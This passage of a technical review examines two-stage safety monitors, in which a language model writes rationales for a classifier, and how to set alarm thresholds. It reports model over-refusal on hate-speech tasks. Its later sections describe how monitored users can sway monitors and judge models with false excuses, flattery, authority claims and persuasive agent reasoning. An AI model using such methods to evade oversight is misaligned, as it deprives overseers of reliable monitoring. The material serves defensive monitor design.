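| Nothing (Llama 3.1 decides) | 0.3 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 58.7 |

On the toxic comments, triggers raised F1 by four points but didn't raise AUC. Only F1 depends on the threshold, so the triggers probably pushed more toxic comments over it without ranking them any better. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might have had the same effect. Llama's own score is so low that refusals or a mistake in processing its answers seem more likely explanations than an inability to recognise toxic comments.

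On the hateful memes, triggers raised both measures. Meguellati and colleagues attribute the gain to offensive words that the explanations had softened or left out. But the classifier also received the meme's original text, so it already had those words. The triggers added a selection of the important words and the names of themes, and a theme such as "Islamophobia" nearly amounts to a verdict that the meme is hateful. Llama's own yes-or-no verdicts had a much higher F1 than the classifier with triggers, although their AUC was lower. Testing the themes and the quoted words separately would have shown which helped.

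Refusal is still a problem with newer models, though some refuse far more often than others. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,178 posts that combined images and text, many of them hateful. GPT-5 refused 261 (22%), while most other models refused very few. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of its tests on hateful memes because OpenAI's server blocked more than 30% of requests. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out closed models to avoid the same problem. As a result, some of the most capable writer models are missing from this research.

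Refusals also depend on the subject. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the time on one dataset and 32.5% on another, which named social groups much more often. If a model like this wrote a monitor's rationales, they could be missing mainly for conversations about religion or ethnicity, including harmless ones.

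How researchers score refusals can change the result. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) counted all 144 refusals as "hateful" verdicts. That may be a reasonable rule for a moderation system, but part of the measured accuracy then comes from the rule rather than the model's judgment. Leaving refused cases out would be worse, because they may include the most explicit material. In a two-stage test, the builder can replace each missing rationale with a fixed marker and report results for the refused cases separately.

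Softened wording does the most damage in systems like SafetyAnalyst, which score the rationale alone.

### Replications and stronger baselines

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) is the closest newer replication, though its writer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was only slightly newer. The model was prompted for neutral background information about each post, and the prompt didn't mention hate speech, to limit label leakage. A small network then classified the post using separate embeddings of the post and the background. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

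| Task | Post only | Gemini's own verdict | Post and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: hateful or not | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Tweets: type of implicit hate | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Memes: misogynous or not | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Memes: type of misogyny | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The background text helped on all four tasks. But on the yes-or-no question about memes, Gemini's own verdict was slightly better than the combination, so a second stage would not help there. The trained classifier had a larger advantage in naming the type of hate, possibly because it could learn how the annotators used each category.

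Most of the gain on hateful tweets was possible without any text written by a language model. ConceptNet, a much older technology that stores everyday knowledge in a database, raised the score from 0.72 to 0.74. It helped less with memes, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.80.

Brook and Markov also counted the cases that the background turned from right to wrong. On the tweets, it caused the classifier to miss 158 hateful posts and flag 187 harmless ones. These new errors make up about 8% of the test set, but they don't show up in the average score because other corrections more than offset them. Some of the missed posts were short, explicit threats, which seemed more like neutral description next to a long explanation. One of the false alarms was a warning against joining a far-right group, which the classifier flagged after the background described the group's ideology.

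No study here gives a single classifier the same computing budget as a two-stage system, but a comparison by Xu and colleagues comes fairly close. It includes two systems, ExplainHM and M2KE, in which a 13-billion-parameter model writes rationales for a smaller classifier. On Hateful Memes, these systems were 75.6% and 75.8% accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 75.6% after fine-tuning on the labels alone. On the misogynous memes, it reached 78.9%, compared with 75.9% for M2KE. Qwen2.5-VL is newer than the model that wrote the rationales, which may explain its performance. But builders can often switch to a newer model too, instead of adding rationales to an old classifier.

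### When rationales lower accuracy

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, tested explanations by four language models on two tasks, classifying 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and judging 750 health claims against medical evidence. Four small encoders fine-tuned with the explanations gained 8 to 19 points of accuracy on e-SNLI and 4 to 7 on the health claims, depending on which language model wrote them.

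These gains don't show how much the explanations would help in practice, because the models that wrote them had the correct label in their prompts. The prompts told the models not to reveal the label, but that is a weak safeguard. The baseline was probably weak too, with only about 600 to 670 training examples.

The same explanations usually hurt larger language models that received them in a prompt and weren't fine-tuned. Average accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points on e-SNLI, and on the health claims it rose only with explanations from Llama 3. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the larger models hadn't learned how to use the explanations. If so, that is a reason to train the second stage instead of prompting it. Randomly chosen explanations did worse than the real ones, but the researchers didn't make sure that they supported the same verdicts, so either wrong verdicts or irrelevant reasons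 could explain the drop.

Rationales can also lower accuracy when a single model writes them before answering. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, once to answer directly and once to write a rationale first. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four arithmetic tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18. On one of those 11, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by about nine points, or about five after the researchers tuned the training settings.

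They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Here, confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N predictions into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m, and a lower ECE means better calibration. Writing rationales improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks compared with answering directly. It tended to worsen calibration where accuracy fell most. On the researchers' fitted line, calibration gets worse once accuracy has dropped by about six points.

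Another of their fitted lines gives a rough idea of when rationales are worth trying. If A is the accuracy of the model that answers directly, the expected gain is about 0.67 − 0.80A, which reaches zero when A is 84%. (The published equation has a plus sign, but that would predict a gain on every task.) The expected gain falls as A rises partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model that is already 95% accurate can gain at most five points. The line was also fitted to tasks other than monitoring, so 84% is not a threshold to apply directly to monitors.

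To find out why accuracy fell, Zhu and colleagues took three tasks and replaced the rationales with meaningless tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of direct answers, so the content of the rationales had caused the drop, not their length. They then read 100 cases that the model got wrong with a rationale and right without one. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases and missed the point in 18, and the rationale just repeated the question in 23. In the other two, the answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

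A downstream classifier that also receives the original input could override some of these rationales, but this experiment doesn't test whether it would. The training data may also have contributed to the problem. The researchers kept only rationales that led to correct answers, so the model wasn't trained on the kinds of mistakes it would make.

The same pattern appears in hateful meme detection. Xu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to explain before answering lowered its accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three datasets, compared with training it to answer directly. The 3-billion-parameter version lost 5 to 8 points. Mei and colleagues also found that three standard ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model to explain first did worse than direct training on all three datasets.

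Their own method, ExPO-HM, reversed this result. Its macro-F1 on Hateful Memes was 81.1, compared with 75.0 for ordinary direct training and 80.2 for the best direct system. But ExPO-HM also learned from labels for the type and target of each attack, so its small lead over the best direct system may not come from writing explanations.

Xu and colleagues found explanations more useful as training material. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model first on written explanations and then to answer directly. Its accuracy on Hateful Memes rose from 75.6% to 81.9%, even though it wrote no explanation before answering. Builders should therefore include a model trained this way, or a distilled one like ARG-D, among the stronger single classifiers they test.

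### Missing comparisons and cost

The table shows which of the seven comparisons the three studies closest to the two-stage design included.

| Comparison | Meguellati and colleagues | Brook and Markov | Dhaini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict only | Yes | Yes | For some writer models |
| Input and verdict | No | No | No |
| Rationale only | Persuasive memes only | No | No |
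| Input and rationale | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the writer model knew the label |
| Rationales shuffled within each verdict | No | No | Random explanations, not matched by verdict |
| Stronger classifier on the same budget | No | No | No |

None of them trained a classifier on just the input and the writer model's verdict. The majority vote that Hu and colleagues tried before building ARG comes closest, but a vote can't learn how much weight to give each verdict. The published gains therefore show that a large model's output can help a small classifier, but not that the reasons help more than a verdict or a short list of categories would, or that rationales are the best use of the money.

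Meguellati and colleagues present cost as an advantage of language model rationales over human ones, but the relevant alternative for a monitor is a classifier without rationales, because people were never going to write explanations for live traffic. Crowdworkers charged about $1,100 to describe and explain 2,000 memes, or 55 cents each. Processing all 9,500 memes cost about $30 with GPT-4o (about 0.3 cents each) and $3 with either of the other models (about 0.03 cents each).

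At GPT-4o's rate, rationales for 100,000 conversations a day would cost about $316 a day, and probably more because conversations are usually longer than memes. If 200 of those conversations were harmful, the hypothetical increase in recall from 70% to 78% would catch 16 more a day, at about $20 each. Twelve of the 16 would need only the writer model's verdict, which takes a few tokens. Rationales also take time to write. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model sampling ten answers per question took about 60 seconds with rationales and 3.5 seconds without.

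The missing comparisons would add little to the cost of an experiment. Five of the seven systems can use the same rationales and verdicts, so the builder can generate these once with the writer model and then retrain only the small classifier. Only the stronger single classifier is likely to need a substantial budget of its own.

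## Setting the alarm threshold

The seven comparisons assumed a threshold that limits false alarms to 1% of harmless cases. In a real service, the limit depends on how many alarms people have time to review. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, a monitor with recall R and false positive rate F has a precision of

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 200 of 100,000 daily conversations are harmful, π is 0.002. At 40% recall, the classifier catches 80 of them. For at least half the alarms to be real, it can raise no more than 80 false alarms a day, which is a false positive rate of about 0.08%.

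Accuracy and AUC are of little use for judging a monitor that must keep its false positive rate below 1%. Accuracy is measured at the default threshold, usually a score of 0.5, where a model may flag a tenth or more of harmless cases. AUC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most one point out of 100. A monitor could catch no harmful cases in that range and still have an AUC of 99%.

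### Better accuracy, lower recall

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested whether language models classify texts better if they write out their reasoning first. One task was to decide whether a prompt or a response was safe. The other, hallucination detection, was to decide whether an answer was faithful to the documents supplied with the question.

The study tested eight models with no extra training, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 to reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. For the safety task, it also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training data. It also used two versions of Lynx, a model already fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. Each text's score was the probability the model gave to "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" as its next word, either immediately or after writing its reasoning.

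The table shows the results for the fine-tuned safety classifier, in per cent.

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| AUC | 88.4 | 85.5 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 19.8 | 3.7 |
| Recall at 1% | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Recall at 3% | 54.8 | 32.2 |
| Recall at 5% | 62.6 | 46.0 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by almost four points but cut recall at a 1% false positive rate by about two-thirds. At the default threshold, the classifier with reasoning flagged 15.3% of harmless texts.

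The eight models without extra training also had lower recall at a 1% false positive rate with reasoning, on both tasks. On the safety task, their recall fell by 2 to 24 points, although six of the eight became more accurate. On the hallucination task, reasoning raised the smaller Lynx model's accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0% but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 46.5% to 35.4%. At a 5% false positive rate, its recall was slightly higher with reasoning (60.5%) than without (59.0%).

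Suppose the safety classifier's rates held in the service with 100,000 conversations a day. A 1% false positive rate would produce 998 false alarms with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, the classifier would catch 80 of the 200 harmful conversations, for a precision of about 7%. With reasoning, it would catch about 28, for a precision of under 3%. A 0.1% false positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms, and the classifier would catch 40 harmful conversations without reasoning and seven with it.

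These figures are only illustrative. Benchmark texts differ from real traffic, and the researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset using its own labels. A deployed monitor needs one threshold for all its traffic, chosen in advance, so its recall would probably be lower in both modes.

### Why wrong alarms look certain

With reasoning, most of the classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when they were wrong. To see how this happened, Chegini and colleagues stopped models after each token of reasoning and measured the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average score also rose steadily for harmless texts that the models ended up flagging. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting texts with high final scores would produce some rise anyway.

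Extreme scores are a problem when harmless texts score as high as harmful ones. If harmful texts still scored higher, the builder could raise the threshold. Suppose 30 of 1,000 harmless texts score above 0.99, along with most of the harmful texts. A 1% limit on false alarms allows only ten, so the threshold has to be above 0.99, where tiny differences in score are a poor guide to which texts are harmful.

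*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports a similar effect in models that grade answers. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over grades averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Using the mean of its distribution as the grade, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better of two answers 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

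Reasoning can still help when it leads to very few false alarms. On CovidQA, one of the hallucination datasets, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging each answer's scores with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2%.

Averaging was less useful for safety. In the five models with published results, it changed recall at 1% by between −3 and +1 points compared with no reasoning. It therefore recovered most of the recall lost to reasoning but had no clear advantage over scoring without reasoning, which takes less compute. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also raised its recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but models generally still did better without reasoning.

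### When token probabilities are unavailable

A builder can't always get token probabilities. Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't provide them, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*). The obvious substitute is to have the model state its confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues compared both kinds of score for QwQ-32B on the safety task, using the same prompt. The table gives the average percentage recall for each at a 1% false positive rate.

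| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Reasoning improved stated confidence, but only to about the level of token probabilities with reasoning. Stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine test sets when the model didn't reason, and on four when it did. The two scores ranked texts similarly overall, so the main problem is probably that models state only a few different numbers. If hundreds of texts score 95, a threshold can only flag all of them or none.

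*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in spam and phishing email detection. Across about 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only ten. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the usual way of setting a threshold on validation data gave Claude a rate of 4.0%. A more cautious method reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

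The 4.0% false-alarm rate probably arose because the first method set the threshold at a score that many emails shared and flagged them all. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at that rate the 1,705 harmless validation emails would have produced about 68 false alarms, when the target allowed 17. A builder can avoid this problem with ties by counting every tied case as an alarm when choosing the threshold.

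Scoring each input several times and averaging the results also gives finer scores. When GPT-4o scored each email three times with some randomness, the averages took 105 different values, compared with 33 for a single sampled score. Recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

A downstream classifier can produce a fine-grained score from a single rationale, even if the model that wrote the rationale returns only text. This removes ties between scores, but recall improves only if the small differences between scores contain information about harm.

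### Would a second classifier repair the damage?

Chegini and colleagues tested one model reading its own reasoning. They did not train a separate classifier on that reasoning, so their results don't show whether a two-stage monitor would have the same problem.

If a writer model starts out uncertain and reasons its way to a wrong verdict, its rationale may show no trace of that uncertainty and read just like a correct one. A classifier that also takes the conversation as input could still overrule the verdict, especially if it has learned which kinds of confident rationale tend to be wrong, as ARG apparently did with "compact writing style".

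Some evidence from question answering supports the more hopeful view. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked models whether they would be able to answer various questions. They then compared two predictors of whether the answers would be right. One was how often the model said yes in 20 attempts, and the other was a simple regression on the wording of the question and the model's reasoning, with features such as length, hedges and the word "wait". The regression did better than the yes rate on three of six benchmarks, most clearly on legal questions, where its AUC was 78.8% and the yes rate's was 47.4%. Features of the question alone reached 66.2%, so only part of the gain came from the reasoning.

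*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to estimate whether another model's response was correct. Its AUC was 86.3%, compared with 61.0% for the responding model's stated confidence. Removing hedges such as "maybe" from the responses made almost no difference. Without labels naming the benchmark and the responding model, the AUC fell to 81.3%.

Neither study measured recall at a low false positive rate. In the Apple results, AUC fell by three points while recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 26 points, so a good AUC is weak evidence of good recall at that rate. Sahoo and colleagues' linear model on judges' rationales is closer to the two-stage design, but they didn't report recall at a fixed false positive rate either.

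A builder can settle the question for her own monitor by comparing four scores on the same cases:

- the writer model's token probability without reasoning
- its token probability after writing the rationale
- a classifier on the conversation alone
- a classifier on the conversation and the rationale

Each score needs its own threshold, set so that all the scores have the same false positive rate. If the full design only matches the writer model's score after reasoning, it has the same problem as that score. If it matches or beats the score without reasoning, it has avoided most of the loss caused by reasoning. To justify using the rationale, it must also beat the conversation-only classifier. With 10,000 harmless and 500 harmful test cases, the standard error of each recall figure would be about two percentage points, small enough to detect differences as large as those Apple reported.

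A more direct check uses only the cases that the writer model called harmful with near certainty. If the downstream classifier's AUC within this group is close to 50%, the classifier can't tell the false alarms from the truly harmful cases. The builder could then add another input, the score the writer model gives without reasoning first. That score takes only one extra token to generate, and the classifier can learn how much weight to give it instead of using a simple average.

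### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that produced 1% false alarms on past cases may produce more on new ones, especially if the builder chose it using few cases. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a method called risk control to allow for this. Their alarm goes off when a safety score is too low. The version below uses a risk score instead, so its alarm goes off when the score is too high.

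1. Finish training both stages and make no further changes to them.
2. Collect n harmless cases that neither stage has trained on, and score them all.
3. For each possible threshold λ, count the harmless cases that would raise an alarm, k(λ).
4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where ε is the highest acceptable false positive rate. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next harmless case as if it would raise a false alarm. With 1,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may allow nine false alarms. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold that flags anything in the sample can satisfy the limit, and even one that flags nothing fails.

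This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of cases the builder might have collected, so an unlucky set can still give a false positive rate above 1%. A stronger version limits the chance of that to δ, for example 5%, by replacing the left-hand side of the formula with an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. The last column below uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for yes-or-no outcomes and is used by Jawad and colleagues for missed attacks.

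| Harmless cases | False alarms allowed, 1% on average | False alarms allowed, 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 83 |

With 1,000 cases, the stronger guarantee lowers recall a lot, because the threshold has to be high enough that only 0.4% of the cases raise an alarm. With 10,000 cases, 0.83% can raise an alarm.

A monitor that rescores a conversation after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each message had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation of 20 messages would raise at least one 18% of the time. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by counting alarms per conversation. With a risk score, the builder can do the same by using each conversation's highest score in step 3.

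In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, the method kept false alarms within the chosen limits. Recall depended on the score. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained on similar cases, but stayed below 80% on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where the scores came from Llama Guard. The method also raised alarms earlier than a more complex alternative that fits a separate model to the scores at each step.

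The guarantee holds for weak scores as well as strong ones, but recall can differ widely. When the researchers scored the mathematical solutions with the solving model's own token probabilities instead of a purpose-built checking model, recall at a false alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. The limits in that experiment ranged from 5% to 50%, and even 5% would mean 4,990 false alarms a day in the running example. The results are therefore better evidence that the guarantee works than that a monitor can achieve useful recall at a limit of 1%.

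The same procedure can limit missed cases instead if the builder runs it on harmful examples and chooses the highest threshold that meets the limit. The number of false alarms then depends on how well the score separates harmful texts from harmless ones. Apple's classifier without reasoning caught 62.6% of harmful texts at a 5% false positive rate, so guaranteeing 80% recall would produce more than 4,990 false alarms a day. If reviewers can't handle that many, the builder needs a better score, because no threshold will satisfy both limits.

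### When future cases differ from past ones

Both guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new product feature, a different group of users or an update to the writer model can break this assumption. Bista and colleagues set a BERT classifier's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on harmless emails from one collection. On another collection, the rate was 2.1%.

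The total variation distance between old and new harmless traffic is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. If this distance is d, the false positive rate at a fixed threshold can rise by at most d, so a shift of 0.01 could double a 1% rate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies the control of AI agents' tool calls, reports that fixed thresholds exceeded their limits more often as shifts grew. It suggests measuring the shift regularly and recalibrating before it is large enough to make the old threshold fail.

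Attackers who change their wording can lower the monitor's recall while its false alarm rate on harmless traffic stays the same. The builder therefore also needs fresh harmful cases, for example from red-teaming, to measure recall.

Recalibrating for false alarms requires labels for only a small part of the calibration set. Suppose the builder takes a random sample of 10,000 recent conversations, of which about 20 are harmful. She can score them all and have people label them in descending order of score until they find the 83 harmless ones that the stronger guarantee allows, which takes about 100 labels. The rest can stay unlabeled because the few harmful conversations among them would barely change the total number of harmless ones. The sample should come from all traffic rather than from conversations that reviewers cleared after an alarm, which have unusually high scores and would push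 the threshold too high.

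## Testing whether monitored text can manipulate the rationale

People whose text is monitored can write it to influence the writer model. Someone with a harmful purpose might add a plausible false explanation, a claim of authority or flattery without changing the rest of the conversation.

### How untrusted text reaches the alarm

Monitored text can manipulate the rationale most directly by misleading the writer model. In the phone-tracking conversation, the user could falsely claim to be the phone owner's father. The writer model can't check this, and if it accepts the claim, its rationale will describe ordinary parental supervision, which the downstream classifier would not treat as unusual.

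A user can also choose words to influence the classifier if the rationale quotes them, because the quotation is embedded with the rest of the rationale. This can work even if the writer model judges the conversation correctly. The model might quote a false excuse in order to reject it, but an encoder that handles negation poorly could still place the rationale close to those of harmless cases. Systems that extract phrases, such as SHIELD, are the most vulnerable because their rationales consist largely of quotations.

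Manipulated conversations can also enter the training data when the builder retrains on recent traffic. If they are labeled correctly, they teach the classifier that a reassuring rationale can be wrong. But if reviewers read the rationale before labeling, the same manipulation may mislead them too. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected plausibility ratings from people and language models for 200 answers to common-sense questions, with and without arguments written by language models. The arguments shifted both groups' ratings, and the models were more sensitive to them. Reviewers should therefore label at least some training cases before they see the rationale.

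Manipulation can also make harmless activity look harmful. A web page could contain text that makes an agent's visit seem suspicious, and enough such pages would fill the reviewers' queue with false alarms.

### Why the second stage may trust a swayed rationale

Suppose a downstream classifier adds up evidence from the input, z_x, and from the rationale, z_r. Positive values point towards harm, and the sum is the log-odds that the conversation is harmful:

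$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{1-P(\text{harmful})} = 0.5\,z_x + 1.5\,z_r$$

If the input and the rationale both have a value of 2, the weighted sum is 4 and the probability of harm is 98%. If manipulation moves the rationale's value to −1, the sum is −0.5 and the probability falls to 38%. A classifier that uses only the input, with a weight of 1, gives 88% in both cases. At the alarm threshold of 0.80 used earlier, only the input-only classifier would still flag the manipulated conversation. Any rationale value below about 0.26 keeps the two-stage score under the threshold, so manipulation can succeed even if the rationale doesn't point towards "harmless".

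The weight of 1.5 may be correct for the training data. Rationales from honest traffic can be better evidence than the raw text, and if few training cases involve manipulation, the fitted weights won't account for it. The raw text may contain signs of manipulation that the rationale leaves out. Once the writer model has classed a false excuse as true, it restates the excuse in the same analytical prose it uses for true ones.

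The example favours the simpler classifier in one respect, because it assumes the manipulation leaves the input's evidence at 2. An attacker could also avoid alarming words, which would lower that value.

False objections can sway large models even when they have the original text. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models classify social-media posts as hateful or normal, then showed them a false objection from a supposed reviewer and asked them to judge the same posts again. On one dataset, GPT-5.1's initial accuracy was 83.9%. A bare contradiction lowered this to 80.5%, and an objection with misleading reasons lowered it to 71.3%, even though GPT-5.1 had drafted those reasons itself. When the reviewer also proposed a different standard for what counts as hateful, accuracy was 63.4%.

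Part of the drop may come simply from asking the model to reconsider. In a later round, a neutral request to reconsider lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by a further 9 to 14%. The objections also seemed to come from a reviewer with some authority over the decision, which should not affect a small downstream classifier. Such a classifier can still give a misleading rationale too much weight, but for the statistical reason in the log-odds example.

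If the second stage is a language model, the rationale's length may also affect its output. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models persuaded other models 21 percentage points more often when they included their reasoning. Meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could work as well as coherent reasoning. In chains of several models, the influence sometimes grew and sometimes faded, so builders can't predict how strongly a manipulation will affect the alarm from the model that writes the rationale alone.

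### Experiments on language model judges

No study here measures manipulation through a complete two-stage monitor. The closest evidence comes from judge models, which resemble a rationale-writing model that also makes the final decision.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. GPT-4o wrote the solutions with deliberate errors, and people checked them. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive passage that left the mathematics unchanged. The passages used seven techniques, including flattery, appeals to authority and appeals to consistency with earlier judgments.

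Among the four judges with detailed results, the largest increase was from 3.88 to 4.19 (8%), for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Appeals to consistency raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, and appeals to reciprocity did so in 23. But persuasion raised GPT-4o's average score in only 14 of 42 comparisons and lowered it in the other 28. The average effects that Hwang and colleagues give for each technique leave out the cases where scores fell, so they overstate what an attacker could expect.

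Two further results matter more for monitors. Combining two techniques raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by as much as 10.6%, compared with 3.4% for the best single technique. Asking the same judge to reason before scoring tended to increase the bias, because the persuasive language became part of its justification. A two-stage monitor passes this kind of justification to its second stage. But the reasoning experiment used only one judge and one benchmark, and average scores don't show how many wrong solutions would have received a passing score.

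*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader assessment, covering 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. Eight of the attacks add or substitute fixed text, and seven search for effective text automatically. The researchers applied them to deliberately poor answers in translation, summarisation, programming, reasoning and other tasks. Some judges scored one answer at a time, and others chose between the poor answer and a good reference answer.

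In the translation tests, the strongest attack combined several fixed kinds and succeeded 94.6% of the time when judges scored single answers. But the definition of success is generous. An attack succeeds if the judge's score rises by any amount more than an automatic measure of quality does, so it would succeed even if the judge's score stayed the same while the added text lowered the measured quality. Across seven kinds, attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time against GPT-5, but on average they inflated its scores by only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

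In the comparisons, judges under the strongest attack failed to choose the reference translation 51.1% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random. That figure includes any mistakes they would have made without an attack.

Judges were easier to manipulate on open-ended tasks. Across three attacks, they failed to choose the reference in 70 to 74% of comparisons between summaries of text or code, but in only 28 to 31% of those involving logic, mathematics or factual knowledge. Judging a user's intent is probably closer to judging a summary than to judging an answer in logic or mathematics.

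*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, a choice or a score. The attack added comments that reinterpreted the facts of a case without adding new facts, and the input labelled these comments as coming from outsiders. The comments reversed 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7%). The reversal rate was 66% on questions that required an overall judgment of a long story, but about 20% on simple factual questions and ratings of film reviews.

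The attacker in that study had advantages that a monitored user usually lacks. It could query Jev up to 100 times per case and received Jev's probabilities after each attempt. A user of a monitored service normally sees no score, and each failed attempt may raise an alarm.

The reasoning in an agent's record can also sway judges. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two web-browsing agents succeeded at nearly the same rate, but judges overestimated the success rate of the one with more persuasive reasoning by 20 to 23 percentage points.

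### When rewriting removes a disguise

A rationale can also make manipulation less effective. A small classifier may respond to an attacker's changes to a text's tone, vocabulary or layout, while a good writer model may still describe the same purpose. FactGuard restates posts partly for this reason.

In a related study, *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite news articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. They assumed that rewriting did not change whether an article was true or fake. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation giving background information about each article. A network then combined the article with the explanation, using a learned gate to control how much the explanation contributed. The researchers compared this system with Sheepdog, a text-only detector trained on articles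 in several styles.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs. The figures for rewritten articles are averages over the four emotions.

| Dataset | Text only: original | Text only: rewritten | With explanation: original | With explanation: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 88.8 | 78.0 | 90.6 | 79.3 |
| GossipCop | 75.9 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| LUN | 92.6 | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.5 |

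Explanations raised accuracy on rewritten articles by 0.5 to 1.4 points. But they helped about as much or more on the original articles, so they barely reduced the accuracy lost to rewriting. On LUN, for example, rewriting lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points with or without explanations. The results support using explanations as extra information but are weak evidence that explanations make a detector more robust.

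The experiment should also have favoured explanations, because GPT-4o wrote them from the original articles, whereas a monitor's writer model would see only the manipulated version. Even so, adding explanations without the gate and its related training task lowered accuracy on rewritten LUN articles to 84.7%, about 2.5 points below the text-only detector.

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) test a setup closer to a real monitor in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. In their system, AdSent, a language model rewrites each article in a neutral tone, whether or not it has been manipulated, and a fine-tuned Llama model classifies the neutral version. This removes the emotional cues that misled other detectors, which tended to treat neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. AdSent was more accurate and more robust than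 the existing detectors they compared it with. However, they used the same kind of prompt to create the attacks and to undo them, so human rewriting might be harder to neutralise.

Neutral rewriting removes a misleading tone but preserves false claims. If a user falsely says that he owns a phone, a careful rewrite will repeat the claim in plainer language and may drop the pushy phrasing that would have made a reader doubt it.

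### Defences and their costs

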